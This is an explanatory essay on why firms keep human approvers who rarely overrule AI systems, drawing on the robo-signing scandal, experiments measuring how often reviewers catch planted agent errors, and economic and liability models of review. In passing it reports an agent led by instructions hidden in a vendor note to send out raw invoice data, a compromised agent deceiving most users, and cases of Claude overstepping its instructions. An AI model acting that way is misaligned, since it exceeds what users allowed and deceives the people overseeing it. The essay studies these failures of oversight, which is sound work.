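# Why firms keep human approvers who rarely change what AI systems do

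## What a nominal approver is

Many firms that use artificial intelligence have a person approve what the system produces before it takes effect. For example, a bank employee confirms a credit decision that a model has already scored, or a programmer clicks "approve" before a coding assistant runs a command. Some of these people catch costly mistakes, but others almost never change anything, and firms keep them anyway.

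An *approver* is a person who must sign off on an AI output before it takes effect, or whose sign-off the firm records. A *nominal approver* is an approver who rarely changes outcomes and lacks the time, information, authority or motive to do so. A person who rarely objects because the system is rarely wrong, but who would object if it were, is not a nominal approver. The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that the approver rejects or changes, and the *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the approver stops. A firm can calculate the override rate from its logs, but to calculate the catch rate it must also know which outputs were wrong, and it usually doesn't know that at the time of signing.

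The *developer* is the firm that builds an AI system, and the *deployer* is the firm that uses it in its own operations. A hospital that buys triage software is a deployer, and a company that builds a tool for its own staff is both. The approver usually works for the deployer, but the developer often designs the approval screen and so has considerable influence over what the approver can see. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or making payments, rather than only giving advice. Bad advice has no effect until someone acts on it, but when an agent makes a payment, the approval may be the last step before the money leaves the account.

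### Does a human in the loop have to do anything?

The usual name for a person in this position is a "human in the loop", but writers disagree about who qualifies. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the phrase for anyone "involved in a single, particular decision" that is made with an algorithm. They include people who rubber-stamp every output and people who are incapable of doing the job. They consider the human "off" the loop only when nobody reviews the individual decision or can intervene in it, as when a hiring system scans résumés and video interviews and rejects candidates by itself.

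Some of the three had earlier written that oversight must be "meaningful" to count. They dropped the condition on purpose because they wanted to survey what the law does, and the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do their job.

Regulators tend to prefer the stricter usage. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which insists on "meaningful" human input, and the EU's AI Act, which calls for effective oversight. They complain that "human in the loop" is too vague to reassure anybody. Where a system makes decisions and the human has no evident effect, they suspect "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The stricter usage makes sense for checking whether a firm has complied with a rule, but it doesn't help explain why firms keep people who change nothing, because it excludes those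 people by definition.

### What real review needs

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim and a claims handler has to approve the refusal. If her queue allows fifteen seconds per case, she doesn't have time to open the medical file. If she has an hour but sees only the software's score, she has nothing to compare it with. A handler who has the file but not the training to understand it has the same problem. If she reads the file and finds a mistake, but a supervisor routinely restores the software's answer, she lacks authority. Even with time, information and authority, she has no incentive to read carefully if her bonus depends on cases closed and nobody will ever trace a wrong refusal back to her, because careful reading reduces her bonus without benefiting her.

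Authority, information, time and motivation cannot substitute for one another. Crootof and colleagues describe sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. The drivers had full authority over the car, a view of the road and a strong motive to avoid a crash, but too little time to act.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

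The approval rate is a poor way to identify a nominal approver, because when the AI system is rarely wrong, even a good reviewer approves almost everything. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and ignore false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. A reviewer who catches 80 of the errors is doing a decent job and approves 99.2% of the outputs. One who catches only five is close to useless, yet their approval rate is 99.95%, just 0.75 percentage points higher.

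If the AI errs only 0.1% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, which is *more* than the decent reviewer in the previous case. In general, with error rate *e* and catch rate *c*, the approval rate is 1 − *ec*. The log shows only the product, and very different pairs give the same one:

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Errors let through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 99.2% | 20 |
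| 1% | 5% | 99.95% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 99.9% | 90 |

A higher override rate doesn't prove diligence either, because false alarms count as overrides. Someone who rejects every fiftieth case without looking has an override rate of 2%, well above the decent reviewer's 0.8%, but stops only about two errors in a hundred. To call an approver nominal, one needs either a measured catch rate, for instance from *seeded errors* (known mistakes that the firm places among real cases), or direct evidence about the approver's working conditions.

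### Robo-signing

There is an unusual amount of direct evidence of that kind from a case that didn't involve AI. Mortgage servicers collect payments and handle defaults for whoever owns the loan. In 2010 it emerged that employees of the largest US servicers were signing thousands of foreclosure papers without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Outside lawyers and a database produced the papers, which a model might do today, but the signers were in the same position as approvers of an AI system's work.

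The banks needed the signature because courts relied on it. In about half the states, a foreclosure normally goes through a court, and the lender has to prove that there is a valid mortgage and that the borrower has defaulted. It can do this with affidavits, sworn statements in which an employee usually attests to personal knowledge of the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010) explains that courts rely on affidavits because they lack the capacity to go through a servicer's books. Often the affidavit was the only evidence the judge had. In *Foreclosed Justice*, his testimony to Congress on behalf of homeowners, Cox (2010) said that under 6% of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one.

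Thomas Cox had also questioned Jeffrey Stephan, the man whose testimony set off the scandal. Stephan led the "document execution team" at GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said he handled 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, with about 400 arriving each day. Six months earlier, in the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he had said "a round number of 10,000". He had received three days of training. He checked the figures and the borrower's name against a computer screen, but did not read the rest of the affidavit or look at the attachments he was swearing were true copies. His pay did not depend on volume, and he believed he was following company policy.

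Stephan also said that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 affidavits would take more than 33 hours. His count of 400 included documents of every kind, such as deeds and mortgage assignments, although the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) treats them all as affidavits. His two statements may therefore be less inconsistent than they seem, but an eight-hour day would still allow only 72 seconds per document.

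The Congressional Research Service reports that eight managers at Chase signed about 18,000 documents a month. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that one of them, Beth Ann Cottrell, had no personal knowledge of what she signed but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

The servicers maintained that only the paperwork was at fault and that they had not wrongly foreclosed on anyone. There is limited evidence against this. According to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*, federal auditors looked at 36 foreclosure cases at JPMorgan Chase and found documentation of the amount owed in only four, and the amount was wrong in three of those. Four files are too few to estimate an error rate. In the Maine case, Justice Levy, dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*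 (2011), pointed out that Stephan's affidavit had left out an agreement that amended both the loan and the mortgage. A signer who never looks at the attachments is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement, with $20 billion in relief for homeowners and $5 billion in cash, according to the Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*. Wells Fargo's share was about $5.3 billion, based on figures in American Banker's *US, 49 States File Settlement of Foreclosure Abuse Allegations*. These sums overstate what the signatures cost the banks, since the settlement also covered lost paperwork and other loan-handling abuses, and the banks earned part of the relief credit by modifying and refinancing mortgages. Several servicers also halted foreclosures while they reviewed their procedures,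 and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that each extra month on a defaulted $200,000 loan could cost the servicer over $1,300.

The settlement was also meant to make the signers real approvers. It required them to review reliable evidence of the default themselves and required servicers to train them, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). Ally had by then set up a nine-day course for employees who review foreclosure documents, according to American Banker's *New Jersey Lifts Last State Ban on Foreclosures by Robo-Signers*.

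### Design and decay

Some firms set up approval as a formality, or knowingly keep it as one. In others, approvers review seriously at first and gradually stop. Approvers in both cases may end up catching the same share of errors, so only the history of the process can distinguish them.

Wells Fargo is the clearest case of a firm making its approvers nominal by design. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found signers who handled up to 600 documents a day without the supporting papers. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duty or power except to sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. When signers told upper management they could not keep up, management shortened the deadline. A March 2008 email suggested that they set aside 30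 minutes a day for a batch that often exceeded 100 affidavits, which is about 18 seconds each.

One mid-level manager then set out with her staff to read and verify every affidavit for two weeks, to show how many people the work needed. Within days there was a backlog, and her superiors ordered her to stop and go back to signing unread. This suggests the bank had chosen not to review the affidavits, since it would have wanted her results if review had merely lapsed.

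GMAC's case is less clear-cut. Cox, who represented banks in foreclosures in the late 1980s and early 1990s, remembers honest affidavits from that time, which suggests that standards across the industry decayed, though he is an advocate describing his own work. But a Florida court sanctioned GMAC for the same practice in 2006 and ordered it to change its procedures, and Stephan was still signing this way four years later. When management knows about the decay and leaves it alone, the decay looks like a choice.

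It is easy to find users of AI agents who review less carefully over time, though nobody chose this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a later test, the company mixed dangerous commands in with the ordinary requests. Nobody had told the testers to sign without reading, but they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automated replacement for the requests.

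### Why a firm might keep one

A firm may have innocent reasons for keeping an approver who rarely changes anything. It may believe, perhaps correctly, that the approver catches errors. It may be introducing a new system cautiously and plan to drop the sign-off once the system has a long enough record, in which case a falling override rate would be a sign of success. Or the sign-off may be older than the software, and no one has bothered to remove it. A firm can also benefit from having an approver, however badly that person reviews. Crootof and colleagues describe how a person in the loop can draw liability away from the firm or spare it a regulatory process. An insurer may ask for human review, a licence or contract may call for a signature, and customers may put more trust in a decision with a person's name on it. Correcting the machine is one of the nine kinds of role that Crootof and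 colleagues list for a human in the loop. A single approver can serve several of these purposes at once, and the firm may never have decided which of them it is paying for.

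## How often approvers catch errors

Many published figures on human review show only how often people agree with the machine. Like a high approval rate, that is little evidence of how many errors they catch. For example, People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases, 95% of the time. To measure the catch rate, experimenters plant errors themselves.

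### Dangerous commands in a coding session

Anthropic planted errors in *permission prompts*, the requests for approval that an agent shows a person before it takes an action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the displayed text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The automated classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which reviews the agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

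The testers added very little to the classifier. They blocked six commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the classifier missed (six of 116) and 15% of those it caught. Six cases are not many, but the difference suggests that commands that were hard for the classifier were hard for people too.

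Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one of these commands, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

The testers probably scored lower because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code, where a destructive command could have hurt them. However, their score was probably raised by knowing they were under evaluation and by how plainly dangerous the commands were. The test also suited the classifier, which Anthropic sells and had designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, and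 Anthropic advised against using it as a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Some of those cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch these actions in real work. An engineer guarding her own production database may well score above 13.6%, but she would need a much higher score to match the classifier.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Neither figure measures how often people catch errors, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. But the contrast shows that users don't approve whatever appears on the screen. They usually have an opinion about a plan, which describes the work in ordinary language, but may have none about a shell command.

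### Higher catch rates in smaller studies

Reviewers have done much better in other experiments with AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Their decisions took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

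Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four refused to let it call the airport, unasked, to confirm the flight. Many people would welcome that call, so Yan's measure counts as errors some actions that a real user might not mind.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested cases where the request itself does not reveal the problem. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can object only if she knows how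 the agent made the file.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
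| The above, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with more information caught more violations, but they took about twice as long and rejected somewhat more harmless requests. After adjustment, the summary's advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference could be due to chance. The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps; each group approved seven of 30.

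These catch rates are three to six times the rate for Anthropic's testers, and I would not attribute the difference to better reviewers.

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were errors, as were half of all requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Participants who see bad requests that often soon learn to expect more. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to normal work. The testers also had to read commands, while Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language.

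### Grades, loans and job applicants

Professionals miss errors in their own fields too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each answer as right or wrong, so a teacher could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest that an AI system had.

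When the proposed grade was too low and was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own grades were still 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. When it was labelled as an AI's, this error was 22% larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

The proposed grade was three points off, so even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague left almost half of the error in place. Teachers left more of the error when the grade was labeled as coming from an AI, but most of it remained even without that label. Some of them may have simply disagreed about what the exercise deserved, which can't be ruled out because no group graded it without a suggestion.

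At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others a generic one that discriminated. According to an earlier summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. They went against the AI almost half the time, so they were not rubber-stamping its advice. But they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

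One likely reason is that discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, so a reviewer who looks at one decision may find nothing wrong with it. The reviewers probably also had their own biases. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias, which presumably came from the reviewers.

### Whether the reviewer improves on the machine

If an approver is there to improve accuracy, the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone. Many experiments instead compare the pair with an unaided person. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions on 48 entries to a competition for health innovations. The evaluators worked alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it. Both groups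 with AI outperformed the people working alone. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions.

A later version of the study is less favourable to the written reasons. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the reasons rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person overrules a wrong recommendation. Digital Health Insights (2026), in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, reports that a *Nature Medicine* study with primary care physicians and laypeople also found that explanations can do harm in some situations.

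No group in the innovation experiment used the AI's recommendations without human review, so the experiment shows that the AI helped the evaluators but not whether they improved on its recommendations.

The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together, compared with each alone, is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It did better than both on tasks where the person outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed the person. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so a person's changes probably make the result worse on more tasks now.

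### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It begins when a reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming her own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are then more likely to agree with the machine. The reviewer looks for a reason to reject the answer, and if none comes to mind quickly, she accepts it. Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

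When errors are rare, accepting is also the sensible habit. Suppose the best-performing reviewers in the table above took a job in which one request in 100 was unsafe, and kept judging as they did in the experiment. In 10,000 requests, they would stop 76 of the 100 unsafe ones but also reject about 1,400 harmless ones, so about 19 of every 20 rejections would be mistakes. Reviewers who notice this will reject less, and because they can't separate the two kinds of request perfectly, they will also let more unsafe ones through. According to the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran a field experiment with recruiters, warned that people whose AI seems too good may be "falling asleep at the wheel".

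Approvers also get tired of checking, because each check takes effort and they almost never find a problem. Many stop checking altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't always help approvers catch more errors, however. Yan had another 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among the people who decided on every action. Part of that gap may be due to selection, because participants got no prompts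 about the types of action they had set to "never". But even counting the actions those rules blocked, the share of out-of-scope actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment can't confirm this.

Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more the machine does, the less practice the operator gets and the less prepared she is to step in.

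Sometimes close attention would not help, because the prompt shows too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 31 of them the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, and in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval. One uninformative prompt was for "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the script. An approver cannot tell from the prompt whether that code is safe. Approvers are even worse off when the agent misleads them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

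Throughput targets limit how much of the available information approvers read. A target of 200 approvals an hour leaves 18 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, that would be enough time to decide from the short description, but it is less than half the time people took with the full log. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that repeated approvals by software practitioners may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

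Pay can affect what a reviewer wants to know. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which some explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

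Finally, rejecting an output usually takes the reviewer more effort than accepting it. Approval takes one click. After a rejection, someone has to work out what to do instead, and the firm may also demand a written reason or a supervisor's consent. A reviewer with only mild doubts will therefore tend to approve. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the Wells Fargo signers, whose managers stopped them from reading affidavits because reading caused a backlog. But there is less evidence for it than for the other causes, since none of the experiments described here varied only the effort of rejecting.

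### Where people catch more

In at least one well-documented case, reviewers noticed a machine's errors at work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

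The hotline staff had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard what the caller said. Someone judging a coding agent's plan is in a similar position, since she knows what she wants to build. Yan's participants were too, when the assistant was going to announce their travels publicly. But a tester looking at an unfamiliar command has little to compare it with, and so does a loan officer who sees one decision from a biased system. This pattern fits the meta-analysis, in which people improved the result on tasks where they were already better than the AI.

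Reviewers don't always use the information they are given. The Greek teachers had every answer marked for them and still left much of the error in place, but they were filling in a survey that earned a charity €0.50, and no real student's grade depended on it. In the innovation study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found from mouse-tracking data that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to reject an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override them. Closer reading may have revealed mistakes, or evaluators who already disagreed may have been looking for reasons to justify an override.

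The frequency of errors probably also matters, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much. Reviewers stopped between 45% and 76% of bad requests when these made up a large share of all requests, and 14% when there was one per session. A firm has little control over how often errors occur, and better software makes the problem worse by making them rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that as AI systems become more reliable, firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

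## When keeping an approver pays: a model of the firm's choice

A simple model can show when a firm gains from an approver and how long it wants her to spend on each decision. The model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Compared with having no approver, a firm whose approver spends *t* minutes on a decision gains

*B* + *s* · *e* · *H* · *d*(*t*) − *w* · *t*

Here *B* is the *presence benefit*, which is what the firm gains from having an approver, regardless of how well she reviews. The AI makes errors at rate *e*, each error does harm *H*, and the approver's catch rate after *t* minutes is *d*(*t*). The *internalised share*, *s*, is the share of the harm that the firm pays for, for example through damages or lost customers. A minute of the approver's time costs *w*. The middle term is therefore the part of the prevented harm that the firm would have paid for.

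Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an error does $2,000 of harm, and a minute of review costs $1. Suppose also that an approver who spends *t* minutes on a review catches a share *d*(*t*) = 0.8(1 − exp(−*t*/4)) of errors. She catches 18% after one minute, 51% after four and 73% after ten, but never more than 80%, because some errors don't show up in anything she can see. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar curve without the 80% ceiling. The curve's shape comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects. When someone searches steadily with no idea where the object is, each extra minute adds less to the chance of finding it.

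The expected harm from errors is $20 per decision. At the start of a review, the approver saves the firm 4*s* dollars a minute, and this rate falls as she continues. The firm wants her to stop when the rate reaches $1 a minute, which happens after 4 ln(4*s*) minutes.

| Internalised share | Best review time | Catch rate | Errors let through, per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 minutes | 60% | 40 |
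| 0.5 | 2.8 minutes | 40% | 60 |
| 0.3 | 44 seconds | 13% | 87 |
| 0.25 or less | none | 0% | 100 |

If the firm pays for all the harm, it wants real review, which saves it $12 per decision and costs $5.55 in the approver's time. If it pays for less than a quarter of the harm, even the first seconds of review cost it more than they save, so it wants no real review.

The firm may still want a signature. Suppose it pays for a tenth of the harm and *B* is $0.50. A six-second click costs $0.10 and catches about 2% of errors, which is worth $0.04 to the firm. The firm therefore gains $0.44 per decision by keeping a nominal approver. If *B* were below about $0.06, the click would not be worth its cost, and the firm would have no approver.

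Over 10,000 decisions, this nominal approver stops two of the 100 errors and earns the firm about $4,400. A real reviewer would cost about $55,000 and prevent $120,000 of harm, but only $12,000 of that harm would have fallen on the firm. Real review would therefore benefit society overall but lose the firm money.

### What makes the review longer

Raising *B* alone never lengthens the review, because *B* is the same whether the approver spends six seconds or six minutes. If *B* rises from $0.50 to $5, the firm has a much stronger reason to keep an approver but no reason to give her more time.

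Raising *s* does lengthen it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs before filing because court sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation would cost them more than checking does.

Having an approver can also change *s*. Suppose a firm without an approver would pay for half the harm, but with one it can shift blame and pay for only a tenth. The shift is worth $8 per decision, so the firm has a strong reason to employ someone. But at the lower share no review is worth its cost to the firm, whereas 2.8 minutes would have been at the higher share.

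Easier checking also encourages review. If the approver found errors twice as fast, the firm would want some review at any share above 0.125, and at *s* = 1 she would catch 70% of errors in 4.2 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when verification took less effort or the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

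### When the AI gets better

If the error rate falls to 0.1%, review isn't worth its cost even at *s* = 1, because it saves at most 40 cents a minute. The break-even error rate at *s* = 1 is 0.25%. Dropping review at that point is the right choice for everyone, since at 0.1% only 10 errors per 10,000 get through, compared with 40 when a careful person reviews the less accurate AI. An automated filter that caught 89% of errors, as Anthropic's classifier did with planted commands, would have a similar effect, cutting a 1% error rate to 0.11%.

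Before that point, a better AI mainly saves time. When the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.25%, the number of errors that get through falls only from 40 to 25 per 10,000, because the firm shortens the review. In Lijo's model, where a long enough check would find any error, this number doesn't fall at all until checking stops being worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the firm knows the AI's error rate. By the formula Lijo uses, the firm would need to check 1,197 decisions thoroughly and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25%. An AI with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass that test only about 30% of the time.

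Trusting the AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, Lijo calculates that believing the AI to be ten times as reliable as it is can add 33.5 minutes per task, including later repairs. Believing it to be ten times less reliable adds about seven. In his experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. People might react differently.

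### Adding an auditor

An auditor can make real review pay without any change in *s*. Suppose sign-off is compulsory, the firm pays for a tenth of the harm, and an auditor checks 1% of decisions and can tell whether the approver spent the full 5.5 minutes on each. A full review leaves the firm about $4.28 per decision worse off than a click, so review is worthwhile only if the firm loses at least $429 each time it is caught skipping one. If the auditor checked 10% of decisions, $43 would be enough.

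If the firm can drop the approver, however, it will do that instead when the loss exceeds about $44 at the 1% audit rate, because the nominal approver brings in only $0.44 per decision and real review would lose money. The firm would keep a real approver only if *B* were above about $4.35. A larger presence benefit can therefore support real review, provided that somebody checks that the review is real.

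### Who should be liable?

The model so far holds *s* fixed and includes only one firm. In practice, courts and legislators divide the harm between developer and deployer, and this division also affects how much the developer spends on reliability. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models the developer's choice together with the deployer's.

The model has two players, a developer and an expert, such as a physician or a lawyer, who buys the developer's AI system. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which pays her more but may harm a third party. The AI recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right unless the AI hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss.

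The expert can pay a fixed supervision cost to check the recommendation. The check detects a hallucination with some probability and never raises a false alarm. If harm follows, the expert's reputation suffers regardless of who pays the damages. The developer can make the AI more reliable than a publicly known baseline, but the expert can't see whether it has.

If the expert is liable (operator liability), she bears all the harm, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and can't charge for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the expert will often check too little. If she cares little about her reputation, she will never check a recommendation to take the risk.

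Operator liability is desirable only if it makes the expert check the AI's output. If the expert wouldn't check under either rule, the rules differ only in the developer's investment, which favours developer liability. In the March 2026 version, De Chiara and colleagues give a numerical example in which a check detects 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas imply that a liable expert would check when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. But operator liability produces the larger total gain only up to a baseline reliability of about 65%, above which the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checks.

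Improving the AI can also end useful supervision. When the developer is liable for harm, the expert risks only her reputation, so she stops checking at a lower level of AI reliability than she would if she had to pay for the harm. A small improvement can move the AI past that level while checking is still worthwhile, which may reduce the total gain.

In the simple model above, a better AI never lets more errors through, because review shortens gradually. But if review is all or nothing, a better AI can let more through. Suppose the firm pays for half the harm and must choose between 5.5 minutes of review and none. At an error rate of 1%, review saves the firm $6 and costs $5.55 in time, so the firm keeps it, and 40 errors per 10,000 get through. If the error rate falls to 0.9%, review saves only $5.40, so the firm stops reviewing and 90 errors get through.

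A more skilled expert can backfire too. If the developer expects her to catch 80% of hallucinations, making the AI more reliable saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if she caught none, so the developer may invest less in reliability.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer is liable if the expert checked, and the expert is liable otherwise. This leads to more checking, but some of it serves only to shift liability. If a court can't find out what the check revealed and the expert has little reputation to lose, she may take the risk even after finding a hallucination.

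When she would take a low-risk option anyway, a check that finds fewer hallucinations shields her from more liability, because she becomes liable again for any she discovers. With $20 of expected harm per decision, a check that finds 10% of hallucinations relieves her of $18, while one that finds 80% relieves her of only $4. This case is the closest the published models come to a nominal approver.

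### Hidden accuracy and unpayable harm

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach a different conclusion about developers. In their model, if the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is best for both her effort and the developer's investment. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume the buyer knows about accuracy. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the user will pay more for a more accurate AI, so the developer profits from improving it. De Chiara and colleagues agree that operator liability works well when accuracy is public. The choice between the liability rules therefore depends largely on whether deployers can learn how reliable a product is before buying it.

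Obidzinski and Oytana then model automation bias by assuming that the user overestimates the AI. She now makes too little effort even when she pays for all the harm. Similarly, in the simple model, a firm that believed the error rate was 0.2% when it was really 1% would skip review even at *s* = 1. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, shifting some liability to the developer can help, but it also weakens the user's reason to check, so the net effect depends on the case.

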